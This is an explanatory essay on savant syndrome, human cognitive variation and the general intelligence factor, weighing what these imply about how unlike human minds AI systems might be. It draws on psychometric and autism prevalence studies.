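# Many forms of intelligence: what savants and human cognitive variation imply about possible minds

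## What the question means and the terms it needs

Kim Peek, an American born in 1951, had learned some 9,000 books by heart by his mid-fifties, but he could not button his clothes or manage the chores of daily life. Darold Treffert, a psychiatrist, and Daniel Christensen, who had followed Peek since 1988, described him in Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*. His case shows at least that a person can have such a memory without the abilities most adults use to run a household. Writers on psychology, and more recently on artificial intelligence (AI), have drawn much larger conclusions from people like Peek, and together these conclusions form an argument in four steps.

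1. Human abilities come apart: one person can be outstanding at one thing and badly impaired at another.
2. So intelligence is not one quantity, of which each person has more or less.
3. So there could be minds of many more kinds than ours.
4. So nobody can read the abilities of an AI, or its motives, off human ones.

Different writers defend different parts of this argument. In *Savant Syndrome*, Treffert (2013) moves from the first step to the second, taking extraordinary ability beside profound disability in one person as a forceful argument that there are several intelligences. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend the later part in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, where they expect AI systems to combine superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns unlike ours. They mention savants mainly as an aside and base their expectation more on AI systems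 having a different architecture and history from animals.

Each step could fail even if the earlier ones hold. Suppose nearly everyone's abilities rose and fell together, with a handful of exceptions. Step 1 would be true, but a single quantity would still describe almost everybody quite well.

Or suppose that human intelligence really has a dozen dimensions. All the people psychologists have tested belong to one species, with brains on one general plan. Any mind able to cope with the world might end up with roughly our mix of abilities, and if so, step 3 would not follow.

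Step 4 has a different weakness, because it infers which minds engineers will make from which minds are possible. Even if the range of possible minds is huge, engineers might build only a few kinds, perhaps ones similar to ours. Step 4 also combines a claim about abilities with a claim about motives, and an argument could establish the first without establishing the second. The evidence about savants is nearly all about abilities. The little it contains about motives is that savants tend to care intensely about their subject.

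Even if one step in the argument fails, the conclusion could still be true, because AI systems might turn out very unlike people for reasons unrelated to savants.

### Profiles, averages and the IQ scale

A *cognitive profile* is the pattern of a person's or system's strengths and weaknesses across abilities, as distinct from their average level. The clinical literature has many terms for a profile with sharp peaks. Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, list eight overlapping labels, including "splinter skills", "islets of abilities" and "cognitive disharmony". They attribute the variety to differing assumptions about how such talents relate to intelligence.

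Measuring how uneven a profile is requires a common scale, and psychologists mostly use the IQ scale. They give a test to a large sample of people and rescale the scores so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. The standard deviation measures spread, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. When scores follow a bell curve, about 68 per cent of people score within one standard deviation of the mean (85 to 115) and about 95 per cent within two (70 to 130). Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130.

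An IQ is a person's position relative to other people, not an amount of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. A machine's score on this scale would show how its answers rank against people's answers, which may be worth knowing but is much less informative than it sounds.

An overall IQ can hide large differences between subtest scores, as Peek's did. A psychologist who tested him in 1988 found an overall IQ of 87, which is less than one standard deviation below the mean and higher than about one person in five scores. But some of his subtest scores were in the range testers call superior, conventionally 120 and up, and others were in the range then labelled mentally retarded, below 70. The psychologist concluded that the IQ classification did not validly describe Peek's ability. That seems right about Peek, but it does not show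 that an overall IQ misdescribes other people, whose subtest scores may be much closer together.

Whether they do is a question about *correlation*, the degree to which two sets of scores go together. To calculate it, we express each person's score on each test as a number of standard deviations above or below the mean, multiply each person's two numbers, and average the products. The result, r, lies between −1 and +1. If r is +1, a person's standing on the first test determines their standing on the second. If r is 0, the first score doesn't help predict the second, at least not with a straight line. A negative r means that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other.

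Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5, with bell-shaped scores on both. For people who score 130 on the first test, the best guess on the second is 115, which is half as far above average, though about a third of them will score below 102 or above 128. Across the whole population, about one person in 22 will have a gap of 30 points or more between the two tests. If the correlation were 0.8, roughly one in 600 would.

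Abilities can be positively correlated across people even when some individuals have large gaps between their own abilities. The stronger the correlation, the more unusual a gap of a given size is. This matters for the move from step 1 to step 2. The existence of people with striking gaps doesn't refute the claim that abilities go together, because we would expect some such people even if the claim were true. The strength of the correlations, and how much of them a single statistical dimension (the general factor, or g) accounts for, bear on whether one number is a fair summary.

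### Savant syndrome and the history of its name

*Savant syndrome* is an outstanding skill in a person with a developmental condition or brain injury, in marked contrast with that person's other abilities. The skill usually lies in music, art, calendar calculation (naming the weekday of any date), mathematics, or mechanical and spatial work. It may be present from early childhood or appear after an injury or illness. Treffert sorts savants into three grades:

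- *Splinter skills* are an absorbed memorising of things like licence plates, birthdays or train timetables.
- *Talented* savants have a more conspicuous ability, in music or art for instance, which stands out against their own limitations and also against their peers.
- *Prodigious* savants have a skill that would earn the name of genius in anyone, with or without a disability.

He admits that the scale is subjective.

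The grades use two standards that are easy to confuse. A skill can be remarkable compared with the person's other abilities, or compared with what anyone can do. A boy who speaks very little but draws as well as an average adult has an uneven profile, which is enough for step 1. Only a prodigious savant shows that someone can reach the top of the human range in one ability while other abilities remain far below normal.

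People wrote about such cases before there was a name for them. Treffert dates the first case in a scientific journal to 1783, in Germany. Treffert (2002) also recounts the case of Thomas Fuller, who understood little mathematics beyond counting. When asked how many seconds a man aged 70 years, 17 days and 12 hours had lived, Fuller took a minute and a half to answer 2,210,500,800, which is correct with the 17 leap years he included.

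The term "idiot savant" was in use by 1870. Joseph Straus (2014), in *Idiots Savants, Retarded Savants, Talented Aments, Mono-Savants, Autistic Savants, Just Plain Savants*, found it that year in the work of Édouard Séguin, a French physician who had emigrated to the United States and who wrote of "the useless protrusion of a single faculty". Treffert gives the usual account, that the English physician John Langdon Down coined the term in his lectures of 1887, but Down himself introduces "idiots savants" as a name already in use.

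What Down did contribute was a set of cases from his own practice, with some careful observation. One boy could multiply three figures by three as fast as Down could write the six figures down, and after two and a half years of almost daily contact could not tell Down's name. Another could recite any book he had once read. When Down gave him Gibbon's history of Rome, the boy skipped a line on the third page, noticed, and went back; in every later recitation he skipped the same line and went back in the same way. Down called this "verbal adhesion", a sticking of words without grasp of their sense. (Treffert adds that the boy could recite the book backwards. Down's account of him mentions nothing of the kind.)

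In Down's day "idiot" was a medical classification. Treffert defines it as an IQ below 25, but Down cannot have used that criterion, because the first modern intelligence tests came almost two decades later. By the late twentieth century the word was simply an insult, and in 1988 Treffert proposed "savant syndrome" to replace "idiot savant". The old name was also inaccurate, since most savants, according to Treffert, have measured IQs between 50 and 70, and a few reach 125 or more.

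The newer label has critics too. "Savant syndrome" is not a diagnosis in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic, having long put up with the stereotype of the "idiot savant". Straus would drop the category and speak of "autistic people who are good at things". He thinks the skill arises because of the autism, not in spite of it. Autistic people often pursue special interests with great intensity, and the public notices when the interest is one the culture values, such as music. He believes most savants are autistic, while Treffert estimates that about half are, so Straus's account may not cover everyone given the label.

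Straus's view also affects the first step of the argument, which treats abilities as separate, so that one can be high while another is low. If Straus is right, the strength and the difficulty in many savants both come from one way of attending to the world. The two would then be connected in a way that an IQ test does not measure.

### Dissociation

Neuropsychologists use a stricter notion of separation between abilities, called a *dissociation*, in which one ability is impaired while another is spared. In the classical form, a patient performs abnormally on task X and normally on task Y. Some methodologists also require the difference between the patient's two scores to be unusual compared with the differences found in healthy people. They add this condition because, as the correlation example showed, plenty of healthy people are better at Y than at X.

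A single dissociation is weak evidence for two separate abilities, because the failed task may just be harder and so the first to suffer from any damage. A *double dissociation* largely answers this objection by adding a second patient with the opposite pattern, since a simple difference in difficulty cannot explain both. *Travel Planning Ability in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* describes one patient who did badly on the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning moves in advance, but could plan travel, and another who could do the puzzle but failed the travel task.

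Even so, the inference from two such patients to two distinct parts of the mind traditionally rests on the assumption that the mind consists of *modules*, components that each do one kind of work largely independently. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* points out that this assumption has drawn extensive criticism. Savants fit this reasoning loosely at best. Most have had their condition from birth, so no injury removed one piece from a typical adult mind, and they have often spent years practising their skill. Their strong ability is also far better than one that an injury merely left intact. A savant's profile may therefore meet the definition of a dissociation without providing the evidence about separate parts that a pair of injured adults would.

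### Neurodiversity

Savants are a tiny minority. The broader variation is called *neurodiversity*, a word with two senses. It can mean the natural variation in how human minds work, including autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and dyslexia, or the view that such variation is not in itself a defect. The idea took shape in the 1990s, largely in online communities of autistic people. Many accounts credit it to Judy Singer, who wrote a thesis on the subject in 1998, but in 2024 a group of autistic scholars, Botha, Chapman and colleagues, corrected this in *The neurodiversity concept was developed collectively*. The archival evidence includes texts by Tony Langdon from 1996 and Harvey Blume from 1997, according to *An annotated introductory reading list for neurodiversity*.

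*Developmental diversity* makes clear that people who hold this view can accept that autism can be a disability. They deny that it is a disease in need of a cure, and many of them attribute much of the difficulty to social barriers. The four-step argument needs only the descriptive sense, because a human mind can have a given profile whether that profile is a defect, a difference or both. Someone who thinks autism is a disorder can still accept step 1, and a firm believer in neurodiversity need not accept step 4.

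### The linear model and two meanings of "intelligence"

The target of step 2 is what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the *linear model of intelligence*, the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale from less to more intelligent. "Linear" refers to the ranking, not to the speed of growth. A forecast that machine intelligence will grow exponentially is compatible with the linear model and usually presupposes it, because a curve of intelligence against time needs a single quantity on its vertical axis. The familiar sequence from "narrow" AI, good at a few tasks, through human-level AI to superintelligence, better than people at practically everything, also places all three on a single scale.

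Whether the model is right depends on what "intelligence" means, and two working definitions are common. The first is that intelligence is what mental tests measure in people. This definition is concrete, because the tests exist and psychologists can compute how the scores correlate. But the meaning of a score comes from the people in the sample. Skill at the puzzles in an IQ test may go along with a wider set of capacities in humans, but it need not in anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that language models can score above the human average on such tests, and that this alone does not justify concluding that the models have human-level general intelligence.

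On the second definition, intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve many goals in many environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt a version of this. It applies to animals and machines as well as people, and it includes abilities that IQ tests leave out, such as finding one's way through a cluttered room by sight, grasping an object with five fingers, or getting dressed. But there is no natural list of goals and environments to use with this definition. Someone has to choose how much weight to give a person's poor performance in the deep sea or a self-driving car's poor performance in a chess tournament.

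The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same step. Under the test definition, step 2 is an empirical question, and strong enough correlations among tests would be strong evidence against it. Under the goals definition, those correlations are weaker evidence because they come from one species on a small selection of tasks. A person could consistently hold that a single dimension summarises human test scores fairly well and that no single scale ranks a human, an octopus and a language model.

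## Test-battery studies: how far human abilities rise and fall together

If intelligence is whatever mental tests measure, we can check whether it is one quantity by giving many people a *battery*, a set of different tests, and seeing how the scores correlate. Psychologists have done this for over a century. Nearly all the correlations are positive, and most are well below 1. Psychologists disagree about how to interpret this pattern.

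### Spearman's general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman published the founding study, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, in 1904. He wanted to know whether children with finer senses were also more intelligent. At a village school in Berkshire, he tested the 24 oldest children to find the smallest difference in pitch, brightness and weight that each could judge correctly about eight times in ten. To measure intelligence, he used a ranking of the children by cleverness at school work. He also asked the two oldest children, separately, to rank the others for common sense out of school. At a preparatory school that sent boys to Harrow, he collected examination results, tested 33 boys on pitch, and obtained a ranking of the music pupils.

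These are the correlations from the preparatory school. Later analysts calculated the last row from his figures.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| Loading on g | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

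All fifteen correlations are positive, even the one between mathematics and music. Spearman also noticed that the subjects rank in nearly the same order whichever subject they are correlated with. Classics has the highest correlations with the other subjects, followed by French and then English.

This order suggests a single source because it is what we would expect if each score had a part due to one common ability, g, and a part peculiar to that test. A test's correlation with g is its *loading*. If g is all that two tests share, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so six loadings should reproduce all fifteen correlations. For French and maths the product is 0.66, and Spearman observed 0.67. For pitch and music the product is 0.43, and he observed 0.40. Both are close fits for a group of at most 33 boys.

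Spearman's boldest claim was that what the senses have in common is the same thing that the kinds of intelligence have in common. He based it on correlations that he had corrected for random error in test scores, which pulls correlations down. He divided each observed correlation by the square root of the product of two *reliabilities*, which measure how well repeated gradings of the same thing agree. At the village school, the sensory tests correlated with the intelligence rankings at only 0.38 on average. The rankings correlated with each other at 0.55 and the sensory tests with each other at 0.25, so the corrected correlation was 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or about 1. But multiplying the correlation by 2.7 also magnified its sampling error, and there were only 24 children. Spearman wrote that this law needed "a much vaster corroborative basis".

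His data already contained an exception. Two marks in Latin correlated with each other more closely than g alone could explain, and so did two marks in French.

### Thurstone's objection and the hierarchical models

Larger batteries produced many more such exceptions. Verbal tests correlate with each other more than their loadings on g predict, and so do spatial tests. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone built his theory on these clusters. He regarded Spearman's g as little more than an average of whichever tests were in the battery, and proposed seven "primary mental abilities" instead: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

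Thurstone reached his result from the same kind of data by making a different choice within *factor analysis*, the family of methods that summarise a large table of correlations by a few underlying dimensions. The correlations determine where the tests lie relative to one another but leave open where to draw the axes, just as a map of towns is equally correct whichever way its grid runs. Spearman's approach amounts to drawing the first axis through the middle of all the tests. Thurstone turned the axes until each ran close to one cluster of tests.

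Thurstone at first kept his axes at right angles, which forces the abilities to be uncorrelated, although the clusters of tests did not lie at right angles. When he later allowed smaller angles between the axes, his primary abilities correlated, and a factor analysis of those correlations produces a general factor again. His theory was therefore closer to the theory of a general factor than it had looked.

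John Carroll's *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged abilities in three layers, with narrow skills at the bottom, a handful of broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. Psychologists have since merged his scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn into the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model. *Cognitive Abilities and School Achievement* (2025) defines *fluid* intelligence as reasoning about new problems without relying on prior knowledge, and *crystallised* intelligence as accumulated knowledge and skill. Other broad abilities include short-term memory and visual–spatial ability.

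Researchers agree more about the top of this hierarchy than about its middle. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* (2025) describes nine broad abilities and over 100 narrow ones, while *Beyond Simple Averaging* (2026) gives 16 broad abilities. Johnson and Bouchard (2005), in *The Structure of Human Intelligence*, doubt that the division between fluid and crystallised intelligence is valid.

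Thurstone's complaint that g changes with the battery now has a fairly good answer. *Just One g* (Johnson and colleagues, 2004) recounts a study in which Robert Thorndike assembled six batteries of eight tests each and added the same 17 tests to each battery. The 17 tests' g loadings in one battery correlated with their loadings in another at between 0.52 and 0.94, with a median of 0.83. If g were an accident of the battery, the loadings should not have been this consistent. Johnson and colleagues also extracted a general factor from each of three separate batteries, and the three factors correlated almost perfectly.

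This shows that g doesn't depend much on which of the usual tests a psychologist picks, though all of those tests come from one tradition.

### What the general factor leaves unexplained

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which looks for such a factor in AI models, reports that the factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) in human scores. This share is the average of the squared loadings, or close to it. In a Scottish sample that took the 11 subtests of a standard adult intelligence test, correlations between subtests ranged from 0.14, for repeating digits and assembling objects, to 0.72, for vocabulary and general information. The squared loadings averaged 48 per cent.

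An artificial case makes it easier to judge whether half is a lot. Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5, and the scores follow bell curves.

If each of the ten tests is scaled to have variance 1, the total variance is 10. The first *principal component* is the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most variance, given that the squared weights add up to 1. Since all the tests correlate equally, each gets the weight 1/√10. The unweighted sum of the scores has variance 10 + (90 × 0.5) = 55, because there are 90 ordered pairs of different tests, each with covariance 0.5. Applying the weights divides this variance by ten, which gives 5.5, or 55 per cent of the total. A single dimension therefore accounts for more than half the variance, in line with real batteries.

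We can write each of a person's scores as √0.5 × g plus √0.5 × s, where g is the same on all ten tests and s is specific to each test and independent of everything else. Only the ten values of s make the person's scores differ. The highest and lowest of ten independent draws from a bell curve lie 3.08 standard deviations apart on average. Multiplying by √0.5 gives a gap of 2.18 standard deviations between the person's best and worst scores, or about 33 points on the IQ scale. Someone who averages 100 would typically have a best score near 116 and a worst near 84.

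If the ten tests did not correlate at all, the average gap would be 46 points. So a general factor that accounts for 55 per cent of the variance narrows the gap between a person's best and worst abilities by less than a third, to 33 points. Some of that remaining gap is measurement error. If a tenth of each test's variance is error, the gap in the underlying abilities is about 29 points, still nearly two standard deviations.

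*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) describes human ability profiles as jagged even though the abilities are not independent, and the example supports this. Step 2 holds if it means that one number leaves out a good deal about almost everyone, which we can show without savants, but not if it means that human abilities are unrelated.

### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The best-known claim that abilities really are separate did not come from test scores. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), the Harvard psychologist Howard Gardner began with what cultures value. A candidate intelligence had to be an ability to solve problems or make things that matter in some culture, and he then judged it against eight criteria:

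- Brain damage can destroy it or spare it separately.
- Savants, prodigies or other exceptional people show it in isolation.
- It has identifiable core operations, such as hearing differences in pitch.
- It has its own course of development.
- It has a plausible evolutionary history.
- People can encode it in symbols, as in musical notation.
- Experimental psychology supports it.
- So do findings from mental tests.

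Seven abilities met Howard Gardner's criteria for an intelligence: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal (understanding others) and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). He later added naturalistic intelligence, the ability to recognise and classify things in nature.

Savants seem to give this theory some support, but they are only a limited guide to which abilities belong on its list. The educational writer Thomas Armstrong gives examples of savants for six of the eight intelligences. Yet calendar calculation, a typical savant skill, has no intelligence of its own. Gardner also rejected face recognition, which brain damage can remove quite selectively, because he thought cultures did not value it highly. A judgement about culture can therefore overrule evidence that an ability is separate. Single cases also cannot settle Gardner's claim that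 the intelligences are independent, because that claim is about how abilities correlate across people.

Beth Visser's thesis, *Beyond g*, tested Gardner's claim that there are eight separate intelligences. It was the basis for a 2006 paper of the same title by Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon. Visser gave 200 people two tests for each intelligence and a separate measure of general ability. Most domains included a nonverbal test. Every purely cognitive test correlated with general ability, and a factor analysis found a large general factor. The two tests with the highest loadings on that factor were a mathematical reasoning test and a classification task from the naturalistic domain, which Gardner had added as a separate intelligence.

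The musical tests, the bodily-kinesthetic tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not correlate significantly with general ability. In a sample of 200, the conventional significance threshold means these correlations were below about 0.14. This counts in Gardner's favour, but it conflicts with Spearman's figures for music, which were above 0.5 for every school subject. His figures came from a ranking of pupils within one small school, which may have reflected diligence as well as musical talent.

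Another result counts more strongly against the theory. Once the analysis had removed g, the two tests in most domains had little left in common, according to a summary by Riot IQ (2026), a company that sells intelligence tests. If there were a separate spatial intelligence, scores on two spatial tests should still correlate after g is removed. With only two tests per domain, though, a poor choice of tests could hide such a correlation.

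Gardner replied in the same issue of the journal. He generally argues that most tests require language and logic, whatever they are supposed to measure, and that the correlations come from this shared format. Visser's nonverbal tests partly meet this objection. According to Riot IQ's *The g Factor vs Gardner's Multiple Intelligences*, she and her co-authors also answered that the general factor appears across very varied tasks, many of them unlike schoolwork.

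The obvious way to settle the matter would be to build better tests and see whether the correlations disappear. Gardner has "not devoted significant effort" to that, by his own account in *"Neuromyths" and Multiple Intelligences (MI) Theory*, partly because he dislikes labelling children as musically smart but spatially dumb. On his website, Multiple Intelligences Oasis, he dismisses any test that claims to determine a person's intellect or potential. That is a sensible worry about schools, but it leaves the claim of independence without the evidence it most needs. Russell Warne (2025), in *Are There Multiple Intelligences in the Human Mind?*, adds that much of Gardner's evidence, such as his account of how children acquire language, fits many theories equally well. (Warne is Riot IQ's chief scientist, so he has a commercial interest in conventional tests.)

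Defenders of the theory of multiple intelligences have turned to brain research for support. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* (2018) matches more than 500 studies of brain function to the eight intelligences and finds distinct patterns of activity for each. Critics call the theory a "neuromyth", an unscientific belief about the brain. Lynn Waterhouse shares that view, but concedes in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth* (2023) that critics have published little evidence for the label. In any case, distinct patterns of brain activity don't show whether the abilities rise and fall together. Two abilities could use different regions of the brain and still correlate across people, as left-arm and right-arm strength presumably do.

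Perry Klein argues in *Multiplying the Problems of Intelligence by Eight* that the strong version of Gardner's theory, in which the intelligences are independent, lacks adequate support, and that the weak version, in which they can correlate, is uninteresting because it says little that is new. The test results favour the weak version, but music and bodily skill are less closely related to the general factor than the hierarchical models might suggest. This makes the weak version more interesting than Klein suggests, at least for a discussion of savants, because music is one of the areas in which savant skills appear.

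### Why a general factor need not be one thing in the head

The correlations could arise because g is something a brain has more or less of, like processing power, but at least three other mechanisms can also produce them. Two of these can generate the ten-test example exactly, without any general ability.

The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a *sampling model* from 1916 onwards. In this model, the mind consists of a great many small independent units, which he called bonds, and each test draws on some of them. Two tests correlate because they use some of the same bonds. If every test uses a random half of all the bonds, half of the bonds in any test also appear in any other test, and the correlation is 0.5. The first component of ten such tests accounts for 55 per cent of their variance. In this model, g measures how much the tests overlap.

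Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) proposed *mutualism*, in which abilities help each other grow. A good vocabulary helps a child learn to reason, say, and reasoning helps the child pick up new words. Each ability x grows towards its own limit K, and the other abilities push it further. If every ability helps every other to the same extent m, growth settles where

x = K + m × (the sum of the other abilities).

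If the ten limits K vary independently across people, nobody starts with a general advantage. Yet with m at only 0.075, the adult abilities correlate at 0.5. In this model, the general factor results from development rather than causing it. *Inverse generalised spin models of answers to questionnaires* (2026) places mutualism within a wider network approach in psychology, which treats a trait like intelligence as a set of interacting parts rather than a hidden cause behind them.

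*Process overlap theory*, from Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway (2016), is closer to Thomson's theory but doesn't treat the processes used in each test as a random sample. Any test item needs some processes specific to its subject and some general ones, chiefly attention and the control of working memory. Many different tests use the general processes, so these produce most of the overlap. They are also a bottleneck, so someone who loses track of the steps will fail a spatial problem however good their spatial ability is. On this theory, g is an index that summarises several processes, much as a price index summarises many prices.

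All these models predict positive correlations, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart. One kind comes from following children over time, because the dimension on which children differ from each other need not be the one along which each child develops. *Beyond Structure and Change* (2026) reports that g described well where children stood relative to each other but did not organise the changes within individual children.

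The results don't fully fit the rival models either. The interactions between abilities were not constant, so mutualism would need a network that varies with age and from child to child. In some phases the main bottleneck was higher-order reasoning or the ability to relate several things at once, whereas a simple reading of process overlap might suggest that attention and executive control drive change at every age.

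The cause of the correlations among human abilities matters for the larger argument because it is easier to imagine minds without them if they come from overlap or development than if they come from a single central power. If mutualism is even roughly right, the correlations reflect how children grow up, and minds that acquired their abilities separately could have the same abilities without the correlations. The models don't show that such minds are possible, but they remove one reason to think they aren't.

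### How often ordinary variation would produce a savant

Spearman knew of striking exceptions. He remarked in a footnote that the best musician at his preparatory school was far from high in intelligence. He did not count this against his theory, because the size of a correlation lets one estimate how many exceptions to expect.

For savants, we can ask how likely a person with an IQ of 50 is to have a particular skill at least three standard deviations above the population mean, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. We assume that IQ and the skill follow a joint bell curve and correlate at 0.5.

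1. An IQ of 50 is 50/15 = 3.33 standard deviations below the mean.
2. The expected level of the skill is half as far below, at −1.67.
3. People with the same IQ still differ in the skill, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87.
4. To reach +3 from −1.67, a person must be 4.67 above expectation, which is 4.67/0.87 = 5.4 of these smaller standard deviations.
5. The chance of that is about 1 in 30 million.

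If IQ followed a true bell curve, about 11 million people worldwide would have an IQ below 55. Ordinary variation would produce at most about one such savant among them in any given skill. Counting twenty different skills raises the chance at most twentyfold, to about 1 in 1.4 million. Clinicians report savant skills in people with intellectual disability far more often than that.

By the same calculation, someone with an IQ of 50 has about a 1 in 37 chance of reaching the population average in a given skill, so a boy with that IQ who draws as well as an average adult needs no special explanation. For prodigious savants, however, either ordinary variation is the wrong explanation or the calculation's assumptions are wrong.

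The answer is very sensitive to the correlation:

| Correlation between skill and IQ | Chance of +3 standard deviations at an IQ of 50 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 740 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.3 | 1 in 73,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 30 million |

If musical ability correlates with general ability as weakly as Visser found, a musical savant is unusual but could plausibly occur by chance. Chance can't plausibly explain savants whose skill is more strongly correlated with IQ.

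The bell curve may not hold this far from the average. It suits traits that result from many small influences, but an IQ of 50 often has one large cause, such as a genetic condition or a brain injury, which need not lower every ability equally. Practice can also set a person far apart from the general population, especially in a skill like calendar calculation that hardly anybody practises. A correlation measured among people who have never tried the skill is a poor guide to the ability of someone who has spent years on it.

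Prodigious savants are therefore probably not extreme cases of the variation that test batteries measure, which makes them poor evidence against g. They are better evidence about what can happen when a brain develops differently or someone spends years on a single skill.

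## Group studies of autistic and other neurodivergent people

If unusual brain development helps to produce prodigious savants, savant skills should be more common among people with developmental conditions, and especially common in some of those conditions. They seem to be. Autism is a developmental condition that combines difficulty with social communication, repetitive behaviour or narrow interests, and unusual responses to sights, sounds or touch. Treffert reports savant skills in about one in ten autistic people, and in about one in 1,400 people with an intellectual disability or another condition of the central nervous system. The two rates come from different surveys, so the ratio between them is rough. The rate for autistic people also depends heavily on what researchers count as a skill and whom they ask.

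### How common savant skills are

The figure of one in ten comes from the American psychologist Bernard Rimland. In 1978 he published a postal survey of the parents of some 5,400 autistic children, about 9.8 per cent of whom had "special abilities" according to their parents. (Meilleur and colleagues, who tabulate the earlier studies, give the sample as 540, apparently a slip.) Beate Hermelin, who spent decades running experiments with savants in London, thought the true rate was far lower. In *Bright Splinters of the Mind* (2001) she gave her own estimate of one or two in 200, which was not based on a count. She seems to have meant only talent that is outstanding by anyone's standard.

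In *Savant skills in autism*, Howlin, Goode and colleagues (2009) studied 137 autistic people, with an average age of 24, using two criteria for exceptional skill. The first was a parent's report of an outstanding skill, above both the person's own general level and that of people the same age. Of the 93 people whose parents answered, 24 met it. The second was a subtest score on the Wechsler scales, a widely used family of IQ tests, at least one standard deviation above the population average and two above the person's own average. Of the 87 people with subtest scores, 23 met it. Eight people met both criteria, so 39 people, or 28.5 per cent of the 137, met at least one.

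That percentage is probably too low, because people who missed one of the assessments count as having no skill on it. In *Extraordinary minds*, the science journalist Linda Marsa (2016) divides the same 39 by 93 and gets about 40 per cent. That is probably too high, because some of the 39 may not have been among the 93.

The highest of these rates, 62.6 per cent of 254 autistic people, comes from Meilleur and colleagues in Montreal. They used a standard diagnostic interview to ask parents about memory, visual–spatial ability, music, drawing, reading and calculation. They counted a skill if it was above both the person's general level and the level expected for their age, whether at the time of the interview or earlier in life.

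In Montreal, only about 5 per cent had lost all their skills, so including past skills can't explain much of the high rate, though the researchers suggest it may. Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka used the same interview questions with another 254 autistic people, counted only current skills, and found them in 13 per cent. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, also counted only current skills, but left out memory, and found them in 25.9 per cent of 2,744 children. Memory was the most common skill in Montreal, at 52.5 per cent, so leaving it out could make a large difference. Average IQ also differed, at 87 in Montreal and 73 in Bölte and Poustka's study. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how generously parents and interviewers judged what was "above" expectation.

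An Australian study published in 2023 shows that reports of exceptional skills in autistic children can depend heavily on who is judging. Parents and teachers rated the same 76 children at autism-specific schools. According to Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children*, which summarises the paper, 53 per cent of parents and 21 per cent of teachers reported an exceptional skill. Their agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A psychologist who then reviewed the reports and interviewed some of the parents and teachers found a skill in 29 per cent of the children.

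*Perceptions of exceptional skills in children with autism* (Clark, Jung and colleagues, 2020), an earlier report by the same team, gives lower figures for parents (29 per cent) and teachers (17 per cent) but the same figures for the psychologist. It defines a "relative strength" as a skill well above the child's other abilities, though it could be unremarkable in anyone else, and a "savant skill" as one far beyond what is common at any age. The psychologist found relative strengths in 14 children and savant skills in eight.

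| Study | Sample | What counted | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rimland | about 5,400 autistic children | any "special ability" | parents, by post | 9.8% |
| Hermelin | none | outstanding talent | her own estimate | 0.5–1% |
| Howlin and colleagues | 137 autistic people aged 11 to 55 | skill above own level and age group, or a Wechsler peak | parents; test scores | 28.5% |
| Bölte and Poustka | 254 autistic people aged 6 to 49 | current skill above own level and age group | parents, in an interview | 13% |
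| Daniel and Menashe | 2,744 autistic children | the same, without memory | parents, in an interview | 25.9% |
| Meilleur and colleagues | 254 autistic people aged 2 to 39 | the same, with memory and past skills | parents, in an interview | 62.6% |
| Clark and colleagues | 76 children at autism-specific schools | skill far beyond what is common at any age | psychologist | 11% |

Most of these definitions set a modest standard. A ten-year-old who reads somewhat better than her classmates and does everything else worse would meet the interview's criterion. The rates of 25 to 60 per cent are therefore evidence that many autistic people have uneven abilities, but we can infer very little from them about how many have a skill that would be remarkable in anyone.

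Among autistic people, these skills also tend to accompany higher general ability. In Daniel and Menashe's sample, children with a skill had an average IQ of 96, and the others averaged 76. In the Montreal sample, the averages were about 90 and 80. In Howlin's study, nobody with a nonverbal IQ below 50 had a talent. Clark and colleagues found no link with intellectual disability, but they could easily have missed one in a sample of 76. Part of the link comes from how a skill is defined, because a more able child can more easily exceed the average for their age. Even so, the pattern is closer to the positive correlation among tests than to the popular image of one ability developing in place of the others.

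### Raven's matrices and the Wechsler scales

All these definitions compare a skill with the person's general level, so they depend on measuring that level properly. Wechsler scales rely heavily on spoken questions and answers, and several subtests have time limits. Raven's Progressive Matrices need almost no language. Each item shows a pattern of shapes with a piece missing, and the person picks the piece that completes it. In the general population, people who do well on one of these tests usually do well on the other.

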